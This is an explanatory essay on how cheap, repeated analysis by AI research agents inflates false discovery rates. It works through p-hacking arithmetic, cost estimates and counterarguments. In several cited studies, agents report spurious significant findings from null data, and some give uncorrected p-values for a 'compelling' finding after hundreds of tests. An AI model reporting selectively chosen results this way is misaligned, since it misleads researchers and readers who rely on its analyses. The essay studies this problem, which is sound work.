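# How cheap automated iteration multiplies false discoveries in research

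## False discoveries, statistical tests and repeated attempts

A false discovery is a false research claim that passes a statistical test. Some are unavoidable, because any test sensitive enough to detect real effects in noisy data will sometimes indicate an effect that does not exist. The share of published findings that are false depends on the test, how plausible the claims were beforehand, and how many analyses researchers run before they report one. Researchers used to run fairly few, because each analysis took up someone's working time. AI agents, which are programs that use large language models to write code, run it and act on the output, can now finish an analysis in minutes and immediately begin another.

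### One test for each claim

Suppose researchers give a drug to one randomly chosen group of patients and a placebo to another, and compare the average outcomes. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the drug has no effect, so that any difference between the groups comes from chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value is below a threshold called the significance level, conventionally 5%, the researchers call the result significant and claim that the drug has an effect.

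The calculation of a p-value assumes that the drug is useless, so it can't also give the probability that the drug is useless. People so often read a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the drug is useless that the American Statistical Association ruled out this reading in a 2016 statement of six principles, which Retraction Watch listed in *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). Getting from the p-value to the chance of being wrong also requires power, which is the chance that a true claim passes the test, and the base rate, which is the share of tested claims that are true.

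*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives a numerical example in which researchers test whether each of 1,000 candidate drugs works. Only 100 of them do, the significance level is 5% and the power is 80%.

| | Pass the test | Fail the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
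| All claims | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the chance that a false claim passes. In this example, 45 of the 900 false claims passed, or 5%, which matches the significance level. The false discovery rate is the share of claims reported as discoveries that are false, which is 45 of the 125 that passed, or 36%. Journal readers mostly see the claims that passed, so 36% is the relevant figure for them. Nobody in the example cheated or was careless, since each drug got one properly randomised test with a single outcome chosen in advance.

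Written out, with *b* for the base rate and α for the significance level:

false discovery rate = α(1 − *b*) / [α(1 − *b*) + power × *b*]

The false discovery rate depends heavily on *b*. If half of the drugs work, 25 false claims pass alongside 400 true ones, and the rate drops to 6%. If one in a hundred works, it rises to 86%. Lower power also raises the rate. Colquhoun notes that power of around 50% is common in practice, and this would increase the rate in the original example from 36% to 47%.

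Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objected that the 10% base rate is an assumption about how poorly scientists choose hypotheses. If scientists' hypotheses are right 55% of the time, the false discovery rate is 5% with no change to the threshold. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra*, replied that the main question was the narrower one of how to interpret a p-value of 0.047 from a single experiment, and that under reasonable assumptions, claiming a discovery from that result would be wrong at least 26% of the time. The objection to the 36% figure is fair, because researchers can seldom measure the base rate in their own field. The figure is best read as an illustration of how much the two rates can differ.

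Colquhoun's first paper used "false discovery rate" and "false positive rate" for the same thing. The reply conceded that the choice of term may have caused confusion, because statisticians who correct for multiple tests also use "false discovery rate", in a different setting. Below, "false positive rate" means the share of false claims that pass a test, and "false discovery rate" means the share of reported discoveries that are false.

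### Attempts, specifications and the history of p-hacking

Each of the 1,000 claims had one attempt. An attempt is one analysis or experiment that someone runs in the hope of supporting a claim, whether or not they report it. Real data allow many attempts at the same claim, because an analyst has to choose the data, the variables, the observations to exclude, the model and the test. One complete set of these choices is a specification. In an example from *Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021), a dataset with 20 candidate explanatory variables allows 1,140 different models, even if each model must use exactly three of them.

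Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used the same arithmetic as the drug example and added a term for bias, *u*, which is the proportion of otherwise negative analyses that researchers still present as findings. If *u* is 10% in the table above, about 86 of the 855 false claims that failed the test become reported findings, as do 2 of the 20 true claims that the tests missed. The false discovery rate rises from 36% to 61%. Ioannidis also argued that findings are less reliable where designs and analyses are more flexible, and where researchers test more relationships with less selection beforehand.

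Ioannidis's title claim, that most published research findings are false, depended on the values he assumed for power, bias and base rate in different kinds of study, as well as on the arithmetic. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called the proof partly circular. They argued that the model weakened the evidence from every study so much that hardly any could have come out as probably true. They agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. Their disagreement with Ioannidis was over the size of the problem across the literature, and his bias term, *u*, still had to be assumed.

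In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the ordinary decisions in a psychology experiment "researcher degrees of freedom" and simulated what happens when a researcher uses them. The simulated measurements were pure chance, so every significant result was false. At a 5% significance level, a researcher who could report either of two related outcome measures or their average got a false positive 9.5% of the time. The rate was 7.7% for a researcher who tested 20 people per group and then added 10 more if the result was not significant, 11.7% for one who could choose whether and how to account for gender, and 12.6% for one who could drop one of three experimental conditions. A researcher who used all four kinds of freedom had a false positive rate of 60.7%.

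"False-Positive Psychology" also shows how an experiment with real people can produce a false finding. Its short report describes 20 undergraduates who listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. By their dates of birth, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Every statement in that report was true, but the full version adds that there were 34 students and a third song. The experimenters checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no stopping point fixed in advance, and collected many other answers, including participants' opinions about Canadian quarterbacks and their fathers' ages. Without adjusting for father's age, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

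The three psychologists later gave the name p-hacking to trying several analyses and reporting the one that came out significant. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to reach significance. By their account, everyone thought this was wrong in the way jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations persuaded the three of them that it was closer to bank robbery. In their 2011 paper, they attributed the practice to ambiguity about how to analyse data, combined with the wish for a result, rather than to malice.

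*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a still more innocent case, in which a researcher runs exactly one test but chooses it after seeing the data. This complicates any attempt to count tests. In the paper's notation, *T*(*y*; φ) is a test of data *y* under analysis choices φ. A researcher who fixes φ in advance runs an ordinary test. One who fishes for a result computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. The innocent researcher computes *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), a single test whose specification depends on the data, so different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable test.

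Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths problem depending on whether it is set in health care or the military. If the effect appeared only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Suppose, to simplify, that there is no effect, and the researcher looks at the results for each sex and tests only the one with the more striking gap. That test comes out significant whenever either of the two would have, which is 9.75% of the time instead of 5%. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, describes the usual defence, that there was only one comparison and so no p-hacking. That defence is correct by the definition above, but the p-value is still wrong, and a record of attempts would contain only one.

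### What a research agent does in one loop

An AI research agent works in a cycle. It proposes something to try, writes and runs the code, reads the result, and revises its proposal in the light of what it read. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, set the steps out in unusual detail for an agent that they put to work on the design of an image-recognition model:

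1. The agent reads its log of earlier experiments and, if it likes, searches the literature.
2. It proposes one change and writes down the reason.
3. It edits the code, enters the plan in the log and submits the experiment.
4. When the job finishes, it reads off the score and records how it compares with the best version so far.
5. If the score is better, it keeps the change. If not, it reverts it. Then it goes back to the start.

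Step 5 is in effect a statistical test, although it doesn't produce a p-value. It tests the claim that a change helps, and the change passes if its score beats the current best. Chance can produce a better score, just as it can produce a significant difference between two groups of patients.

Other systems nest one loop inside another. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), the inner loop runs a series of queries, such as data analyses and literature searches, to test a single hypothesis, and the outer loop picks the next hypothesis. A scientist may choose or rewrite that hypothesis, or leave the choice to the system. Such a system can therefore make many attempts to test a single hypothesis.

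When the agent works on a fixed dataset, the cycle looks much like the behaviour that Simmons and colleagues simulated. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a table of 100 invented people and asked for interesting patterns. The table was null data, meaning it was constructed to contain no effect. Within minutes the agent reported that better-educated people have fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Asked whether the analysis was robust after so many comparisons, it counted about 25 tests, corrected for them and withdrew the finding. In a fresh session on the same table, the agent reported that women have twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). That is hard to reconcile with the first session, in which it had supposedly compared all the groups and found nothing so strong. Two sessions are only anecdotal evidence, but they show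 how one agent can try many specifications without anyone keeping count.

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that human time and expertise used to limit the number of plausible analyses, and that agents remove this bottleneck. The limits that replace it vary by system. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Kahn also cites a description of the agent's instructions as including a rule for when to stop, but a summary of the instruction file, *karpathy/autoresearch*, lists a five-minute limit on each run and an order never to stop the overall loop.

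Other research agents have been given similar instructions. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, told their agent to run "until manually stopped", and a script typed "Continue" whenever it paused, until the user judged that there had been enough iterations, typically 50 to 200. The instructions in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) set a maximum number of loops, forbid the agent to finish before reaching it, and tell the agent to "think harder" if it runs out of ideas. That maximum is an iteration budget, the number of attempts that a person or system may make before it must report. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instead sets a minimum total running time for experiments, and does not accept null results or a failed approach as reasons to end early. Safdar and Saadeldin's listing has no stopping condition. Their agent ran about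 a hundred experiments in ten weeks before the team ended the programme, partly because the gains had levelled off.

Agents may stop early if left alone. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), the agents tended to settle on the first defensible answer after one shallow pass. The researchers treated this as a fault and added an outside program that rejected early finishes and sent the agent back to work. In one logged run, the agent kept the baseline after the extra search, so more attempts need not produce a positive claim. Human analysts stop when they run out of time, money or patience. If designers remove an agent's own tendency to stop, and another attempt costs almost nothing, it is unclear what would end the search.

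## The case that the iteration budget now sets the false discovery rate

A search ends when it reaches its iteration budget, if nothing else ends it first. That budget may be one line in an instruction file, and changing it from 20 to 200 takes a second. Several researchers warned in 2026 that search that takes so little effort makes statistical findings harder to trust. The strongest version of this worry is that the iteration budget now sets the false discovery rate, so whoever picks the number of attempts also picks, knowingly or not, the share of discoveries that are false.

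### Several attempts at each claim

Take the 1,000 candidate drugs again, with 100 that work, a 5% significance level and 80% power. This time the researchers make *k* attempts at each drug and report a discovery if any attempt is significant. Suppose the attempts are independent, as they would be if each one recruited new patients. A useless drug fails a single attempt with probability 0.95, so it fails all *k* of them with probability 0.95ᵏ, which gives

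false positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

Repeated testing also produces more true positives, since a drug that works fails all k attempts with probability only 0.2ᵏ. But 80 of the 100 working drugs passed the first time, so further attempts can add at most 20 more.

| Attempts per claim | False positive rate | False claims that pass | True claims that pass | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
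| 1 | 5% | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 88 | 96 | 48% |
| 5 | 23% | 204 | 100 | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 577 | 100 | 85% |
| 100 | 99% | 895 | 100 | 90% |

The first few extra attempts cause most of the increase in the false discovery rate. Five attempts raise it from 36% to 67%, and a person with a spreadsheet can easily make that many in an afternoon. Research was therefore already at risk before agents arrived. The argument is that people usually stopped somewhere in the upper rows of the table, while nothing in particular makes an agent stop there.

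With 100 attempts per drug, nearly every claim reaches significance, true or false. The false discovery rate is then 90%, the share of tested drugs that don't work. With one attempt per drug, a significant result raises the chance that the drug works from 10% to 64%. With five attempts it raises the chance to only 33%, and with 20 to 15%. With 100 the chance stays at about 10%, so a reader learns almost nothing from the result about whether the drug works.

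The base rate therefore also limits how high the false discovery rate can go. If half of the drugs work, 20 attempts at each raise the rate from 6% to 39%, and no number of attempts can take it past 50%. The iteration budget sets the rate only between a floor that depends on the test and a ceiling that depends on the claims, but that range is wide for speculative claims.

Journals often ask for more than one significant result, which might seem to solve the problem. Economists, for example, usually submit robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with a different sample, set of controls or method. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, works out what such checks are worth when the researcher picks them from a larger set. Suppose the researcher runs *n* tests and the journal wants at least *m* significant ones. Write A₁ for the chance of finding that many if the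 claim is true, and A₀ for the chance if it is false. With *b* for the base rate as before, an editor who receives a qualifying paper should believe that

probability that the claim is true = *b* × A₁ / [*b* × A₁ + (1 − *b*) × A₀]

Sekeres proves that if *m* stays fixed while *n* grows, both A₁ and A₀ approach 1 and the whole expression falls back to *b*. The drug example shows how fast this can happen. Three significant results from three independent tests would be very strong evidence, with a false discovery rate of about 0.2%. The rate is 40% if the researcher ran 20 tests to find the three and 89% if she ran 100, but the editor sees the same three results in every case.

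A demanding standard keeps some of its value when only a few analyses are reasonable, because a researcher can run all of them and still fail to meet it. Sekeres warns that this protection weakens if the number of reasonable tests grows as testing gets cheaper, or if the researcher can move on to another hypothesis.

### More claims, and worse claims

Researchers could instead use automated analysis to test more claims, once each. If they test 10,000 drugs of the same quality as the first 1,000, they get 450 false discoveries and 800 true ones, and the false discovery rate is still 36%. There are ten times as many false papers that people might read and perhaps act on, but each paper is as believable as before.

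*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully automated research system of the same name from the company Analemma. In its first public deployment, the system produced 166 papers, each built around a single hypothesis, on 67 topics in AI. When an experiment clearly tests a hypothesis and fails to support it, the system can write that up as a negative result. A project may contain several experiments, so there may have been more than 166 attempts. Still, most of the scale comes from the number of claims, and the failures stay visible.

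Testing more claims raises the false discovery rate if the added claims are less likely to be true. Suppose researchers still test their best 1,000 candidates, of which 10% work, and cheap testing adds another 9,000, of which 1% work (the base rate that gave 86% earlier). They would report about 490 false discoveries and 152 true ones, a false discovery rate of 76%, even though nobody repeated a test or hid a result.

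There is some reason to expect the added claims to be worse. When testing was expensive, a paper's existence was a sign that its author thought the question worth checking, and *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* argues that cheap testing removes much of this information. If a test costs a dollar, it is worth trying a hunch that no one would have spent a month on. The added claims could instead be better if agents are better than people at choosing hypotheses. Both possibilities are hard to check because the base rate is so hard to measure.

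The two routes also reinforce each other. A lower base rate raises the limit that the false discovery rate approaches as attempts are repeated. If 1% of the claims tested are true, unlimited attempts lead to a false discovery rate of 99%.

### Searching until something stops the search

The formula for *k* attempts takes *k* as given. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2023) presents an economic model of what determines *k*. In the model, a researcher tests a claim by running one experiment after another, each on a new dataset of the same size. She gains more from a significant result than from an insignificant one, because journals prefer to publish it, and she can report only her best result.

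Every experiment uses up some of a researcher's resources, and she doesn't know in advance how long they will last. McCloskey and Michaillat count money, manpower, access to data, coauthors' time, the time left before a rival publishes, and stamina as resources. The completion probability, *g*, is the chance that she can finish one more attempt before having to stop. They choose a distribution for the resource limit that keeps *g* the same however many attempts she has already made.

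Her best strategy is to stop after a significant result, since no other result would bring a greater reward, and to continue after an insignificant one, since at worst she runs out of resources and reports an insignificant result anyway. She never decides that another attempt isn't worth the expense, but that possibility matters a great deal for proposals to charge for attempts.

Now suppose that the claim is false. She goes on from one attempt to the next only if she finished it, which has probability *g*, and it was insignificant, which has probability 0.95. So she certainly starts a first attempt, starts a second with probability 0.95*g*, a third with probability (0.95*g*)², and so on. Adding these up gives

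expected number of attempts = 1 + 0.95*g* + (0.95*g*)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95*g*)

This count includes a last attempt that she may have to abandon halfway.

The false positive rate comes from a similar sum. Consider only researchers who finish at least one attempt, since the others have nothing to report. The first attempt is significant with probability 0.05. To succeed on the second, she must fail on the first, finish the second and find it significant, which has probability 0.95*g* × 0.05. The third adds (0.95*g*)² × 0.05, and the total is

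false positive rate = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95*g*)

In other words, the false positive rate is the significance level multiplied by the expected number of attempts. The table below gives some values. It also shows the average number of attempts her resources would allow if she never found anything, and the false discovery rate if all 1,000 drugs had a researcher like her. That average is 1/(1 − *g*) for a researcher who finishes at least one attempt.

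| Completion probability *g* | Attempts that resources allow | Attempts made on a false claim | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.2 | 21% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 76% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 17 | 84% | 88% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 98% | 90% |

The average number of attempts the researcher makes levels off at 20, because she stops at her first success and a false claim has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding each time. This average is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Between the last two rows, the resources grow tenfold and she runs about three more experiments on average, yet the share of false claims that she correctly reports as insignificant drops from 16% to 2%. A larger budget matters even when she doesn't use it up, because it lets her continue through a longer run of failures.

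When a resource limit allows 100 attempts on average, the false positive rate is 84%, compared with 99% when it allows exactly 100. The rate is lower because the limit varies by chance. Some researchers run out after ten or twenty attempts, and they are the ones who report that they found nothing. An agent with a fixed budget of 100 can always make all 100 attempts.

When a claim is true and the test has 80% power, the first attempt usually succeeds. McCloskey and Michaillat calculate that the expected number of attempts is then below 1.25, whatever the value of *g*. Almost all of any extra budget therefore goes to false claims, or to true ones that the test is too weak to detect.

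As *g* approaches 1, so does the false positive rate, because every researcher eventually gets a significant result. McCloskey and Michaillat, citing a 1954 paper by the statistician Francis Anscombe, call this experimenting to reach a foregone conclusion. They argue that even in less extreme cases, anything that raises the completion probability leads to more p-hacking, so the significance threshold should be stricter for teams with more time, money or staff, and should rise when technology such as the online survey makes p-hacking easier. The threshold they compute grows without limit as *g* approaches 1.

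McCloskey and Michaillat estimated *g* from a review of 16 projects that had followed medical studies from approval onwards, some of them dating from the 1960s. The projects could establish what happened to 4,563 studies, of which 658 (14.4%) never started. Of the 3,677 that started and had ended by follow-up, 243 (6.6%) stopped before anyone analysed the data. About 20% of approved studies therefore never produced a result, so they set *g* at 0.8. The first row of the table uses this value and gives a false positive rate of 21%.

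This calibration is rough, and they call it an illustration. It measures how often people abandon an entire medical study, which requires recruiting patients and sometimes waiting years, and the model applies the same 20% to every later attempt. A researcher who already has a dataset and wants to try another regression will surely run out of resources less often than that, even without an agent. If so, 21% was too low for many fields in 2023. For an agent working on data it already has, 0.8 is plainly too low, and the more useful question is by how much.

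### What an attempt costs in 2026

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether agents with opposing beliefs would reach opposing conclusions. Each agent worked through ten rounds of analysis on a dataset, fitting ten statistical models per round, and then chose one of the 100 specifications to report. One run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

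That is 1.7 cents and nine seconds for each specification. It takes 20 independent attempts on average for a false claim to pass a test at the 5% level, which would cost 34 cents and take three minutes. Specifications on a single dataset are not independent, so the real cost would be higher, but even a hundred times that amount, $34, is less than a day's pay for an analyst in most countries where people do this work.

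Larger units of research are cheap as well. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for one exchange-traded fund, about 7 billion rows, and asked each to test six hypotheses about how well the market worked. Each agent wrote a report, revised it after reading reviews by other AI systems, and revised it again after seeing the top-rated reports. The exercise took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or $3.46 for each of the 450 agent runs. Gao and Xiao modelled it on a human study that took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work.

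*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one version of The AI Scientist, a system that takes a machine-learning project from initial idea to finished manuscript, costs roughly $10–15 per paper. If a whole paper counts as one attempt, 20 attempts cost $200–300.

Fishman and Sekeres tried to measure directly how much time automation saves, in a working paper that the blogger dyb summarises in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. An agent reproduced the main result of an economics paper in 14 minutes. The fastest human reanalysis in a replication project took 40 hours, and the average was 13 days. Compared with the fastest human, the agent was about 172 times faster. This figure comes from one timing of one agent against an unusually quick human, so it could easily be much higher or lower for other kinds of work.

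The exact size of the fall in cost does not matter much. In McCloskey and Michaillat's model, we can convert a fall in cost into a new completion probability, *g*, if we assume that each attempt uses a fixed amount of resources. When attempts become 172 times cheaper, 172 new ones use the same resources as one old one, so the chance of finishing all 172 must equal the old *g*. Starting from 0.8, the new *g* is the 172nd root of 0.8, or 0.9987, and the false positive rate is 98%. If the cost had fallen only tenfold, *g* would be 0.978 and the false positive rate 70%. Most of the harm in the model therefore comes from the first tenfold reduction, which is a cautious reading of the prices above.

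The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that agents save every kind of resource equally. They save labour and stamina, but they don't recruit patients or stop a rival from publishing first. A new clinical trial costs about as much as it did before, so the probability of completing another one has hardly changed. The argument applies to research in which the next attempt needs only computation.

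Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, puts this in terms of the cost of one more run and the number of defensible ways to run it. Experiments on people can be run in many ways, but the cost of recruiting and paying participants discourages researchers from trying them all. Machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave less to vary. Behavioural experiments that replace human participants with AI agents are both cheap and flexible, because another configuration takes "seconds and pennies" and the researcher can change the model, the wording of the prompt, the rules for discarding answers and much else.

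Vaccaro tested how much the choices matter by measuring whether an initial number pulls language models' later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. Across 2,430 specifications, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. By choosing among them, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could even have found three models that agreed.

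People who work with agents in other fields describe the same change. In economics, Shin's *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) observes that agents make it fast and cheap to search over specifications, and that they also widen the range of choices readers never see. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes the change in A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Analysts' hours used to limit the search for a significant difference, but that search "now has no such brake."

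Use of these tools is already common. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. Regular use doesn't imply an unlimited search, since many of those economists may only be cleaning data.

Fa and Culjak explain why the benefits of automated iteration in software don't carry over to science. A coding agent checks each version of a program against tests that a wrong program will usually fail, so each round helps rule out wrong programs. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset can change how it prepares the data or which model it fits, but it makes no new measurements, so further rounds mostly add to the explanations that the data could support. The formula for *k* attempts shows a similar contrast. If a wrong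 program had one chance in a million of passing its tests, a thousand attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a false positive. At one chance in twenty, a thousand attempts would almost certainly produce one.

### What the argument assumes

The figures above for repeated attempts all assume that the attempts are independent. This holds in McCloskey and Michaillat's model because each attempt collects new data. It roughly holds in the experiments Vaccaro describes, where each run draws new answers from the AI participants. It does not hold for an agent that fits 100 models to one table, because those models share most of the table's chance patterns. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), ten rounds of search on the same data raised the false positive rate from 5% to between 9.6% and 12.5%, while the formula for independent attempts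 gives 40%.

The argument also depends on selective reporting. A reader who sees all 100 specifications, five of them significant, has no reason to believe the claim. A large iteration budget therefore does no harm by itself, and researchers could use it to make research more reliable. Gao and Xiao do this with a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible specification and reports all the results. In their system, one agent lists the choices that researchers could have made in a published paper, another removes the invalid ones, and a third runs the rest. The system produced 1,755 estimates for ten published studies, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper.

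A multiverse analysis now takes little more effort to request than an ordinary one. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) describes how Claude Code, given the data files from a study of image labelling and very little specific advice, came up with a range of alternative models and suggested varying the statistical assumptions as well. A researcher can then publish all the analyses or only the one that looks best.

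Readers would struggle to detect this selection. In the study by Miao and colleagues, 137 of the 160 analyses that the agents chose to report passed another AI system's review for major methodological errors, and most of a sample also passed review by people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field. The reviewers judged each analysis on its merits and could not know about the 99 others that the agent had left out.

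In McCloskey and Michaillat's model, journals create the incentive to select, but a prompt can create it too. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four recent agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument, and it supports the direction of the effect more than the exact formula. Three of the four agents counted a median of 312 to 378 tests in their reports of significant findings. If that many tests were independent and the agents always reported a success, they should have produced a false positive every time. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest agents, did so in 54% of cases, about eleven times the nominal 5% but well short of 100%. Overlap between the tests probably explains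 some of the shortfall, and the agent's restraint may explain some too.

Finally, the argument depends on nobody correcting for the search. If readers knew that a p-value of 0.03 was the best of 300, they could demand much stronger evidence. McCloskey and Michaillat doubt that ordinary corrections can help, since outsiders can't observe how many experiments a scientist ran. An agent can at least count its own tests, and the three that reported those large counts did correct nearly all of their significant findings somewhere in their reports. But the p-value each gave for its single compelling finding was uncorrected.

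## The case that cheap attempts do less harm than their number suggests

Attempts on the same data overlap, so they carry less risk of a false discovery than the formula for independent attempts predicts. There are other reasons to think harm grows more slowly than the number of attempts. Chance alone hardly ever produces a very large effect, machine-learning researchers have reused the same test data for years with less trouble than many feared, and a computer can check some claims exactly.

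### Attempts on the same data overlap

Suppose an analyst tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure and gets p = 0.40. She repeats the test without the two oldest patients and gets p = 0.37. The second attempt had little chance of reaching significance, because it used almost the same data as the first.

The effective number of attempts measures this overlap. It is the number of independent attempts that would give the same false positive rate as the overlapping ones. To find it, set 1 − 0.95ᵏ equal to the observed false positive rate and solve for *k*:

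effective number of attempts = ln(1 − false positive rate) / ln(0.95)

In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, the false positive rate after ten rounds of search was 11.1% across eleven language models. About 2.3 independent attempts, each with a 5% false positive rate, would produce the same result (ln(0.889) / ln(0.95) ≈ 2.3). In the example of the 1,000 drugs, that would raise the false discovery rate from 36% to between 50% and 56%, compared with 78% for ten independent attempts.

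Even 2.3 attempts may be too high. The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, had a false positive rate of 7.5% instead of 5%, so part of the excess did not come from searching. Replacing 0.95 with 0.925 in the formula makes ten rounds equivalent to only 1.5 attempts.

The number is low partly because the agents had little to vary. Every round estimated the same effect on the same outcome for the same people, and changed only which facts about their past the analysis adjusted for. The simulated researcher in "False-Positive Psychology" could also switch outcomes, drop a condition and add participants. Her false positive rate was 60.7%, which is about what 18 independent attempts would produce. The rates of 54% to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues measured correspond to between 15 and about 76 independent attempts, although three of their four agents counted more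 than 300 tests. A large search whose tests overlap is therefore equivalent to far fewer independent attempts, but it can still make a false positive more likely than not.

In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) measured overlap in searches for trading strategies. In a typical run, an agent proposed about 100 strategies and tested each on the same historical prices. With GPT-4.1, more than 60% of the strategies had returns correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of an earlier one. By one measure, 100 strategies amounted to 6 to 8 independent streams of returns; by another, 10 to 32. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) gives a similar ratio for a different financial search, in which about 200 configurations covered roughly 25 structurally distinct hypotheses.

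The figure of 6 to 8 for Gençay's searches counts the independent ingredients in the strategies. A search can also blend those ingredients, so we can't find its false positive rate by putting 7 into the formula for independent attempts, which would give 30%. If seven independent strategies are all worthless, the best possible blend has a squared test statistic equal to the sum of their seven squared test statistics. It passes a 5% test if that sum exceeds 3.84, which happens about 80% of the time. An agent that could try every blend would therefore have the same false positive rate as one that made 31 independent attempts. A real search of 100 strategies tries far fewer blends, so its effective number of independent attempts could be anywhere from a handful to a few dozen.

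A designer can also tell the agent to diversify in order to raise the effective number, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), an agent designed the range of settings from which an automated tuner built its models. The average correlation between the models in a combined predictor fell from 0.98 to 0.87 for one type of model, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for another. In Gençay's ungated searches, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 44 distinct hypotheses per run and GPT-4.1 tried 25, yet by the more generous measure a run of either model was equivalent to about 23 independent trials. Different ideas about the same few hundred shares seem to have made or lost money on the same days.

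Switching to another model may not help much either. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents, each running a different model, judged the same 2,737 warnings from a software security scanner. All four were wrong about 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the shared errors came from a single repository where the answer key may be wrong, but excluding that repository still leaves 309, against an expected 65. The comparison with p-hacking is loose, because these are errors of judgement rather than chance patterns in data.

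An agent can get new attempts more reliably from new data than from reanalyzing the same data. If it can download another year of a survey, or the same survey from another country, its next attempt is nearly independent of the last. Overlap between attempts therefore protects readers from false discoveries much less when an agent has access to an archive than when it has one fixed table.

### Very large effects are expensive to find by chance

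Economists have published more than 300 "factors", variables that help explain why some shares earn higher returns than others. Some economists suspect that most of these come from p-hacking. In *The Limits of p-Hacking*, Chen (2019) calculated how much searching it would take to produce them if every factor were noise. The calculation uses t-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors (the typical size of their chance variation). A t-statistic of about 2 corresponds to the 5% significance level.

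Chen imagines 10,000 economists who each test one factor a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year. They would need 15 million years to produce 316 published factors. In the later journal version, *The Limits of p‐Hacking* (Chen, 2021), 10,000 researchers each test eight factors a day and would need hundreds of years.

The two figures differ so much mainly because they count the attempts needed to produce different results by chance. The 2019 model has to reproduce the whole spread of published t-statistics, around 10% of which exceed 8 in one of the datasets. It can do so only if journals reject nearly everything smaller, which leaves about 100 trillion unpublished factors for each published one. The 2021 figure is based on the dozens of published t-statistics above 6. Producing thirty of those by chance would take about 15 billion independent attempts, or roughly 500 years at 80,000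 a day. In both versions, Chen concludes that p-hacking alone can't explain the factors and that many of them must reflect something real about stock returns.

Agents change what the attempts in this thought experiment cost. The table shows how many independent attempts it takes, on average, for a false claim to reach a given t-statistic in either direction, and what those attempts would cost at the $1.68 per hundred specifications that Miao and colleagues paid.

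| t-statistic above | Average attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | $0.37 |
| 3 | 370 | $6.20 |
| 4 | 15,800 | $265 |
| 5 | 1.7 million | $29,000 |
| 6 | 507 million | $8.5 million |

A single t-statistic above 6 is still out of reach for nearly anyone who wants to publish a paper, but the labour that made Chen's 2019 scenario absurd has become much cheaper. At nine seconds per attempt, 10,000 agents could make the 15 billion attempts in about five months, for some $255 million. The scenario remains absurd, since it would cost more than a trillion dollars for every published factor.

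The table also assumes, as Chen did, that the attempts are independent. Chen's reason was that the returns of published factors have an average correlation of only 0.03. When attempts on a single dataset overlap heavily, paying for more of them may not be enough to produce a high t-statistic. An agent that could try every blend of seven worthless strategies would find a t-statistic above 6 in about seven datasets out of a million, however long it searched.

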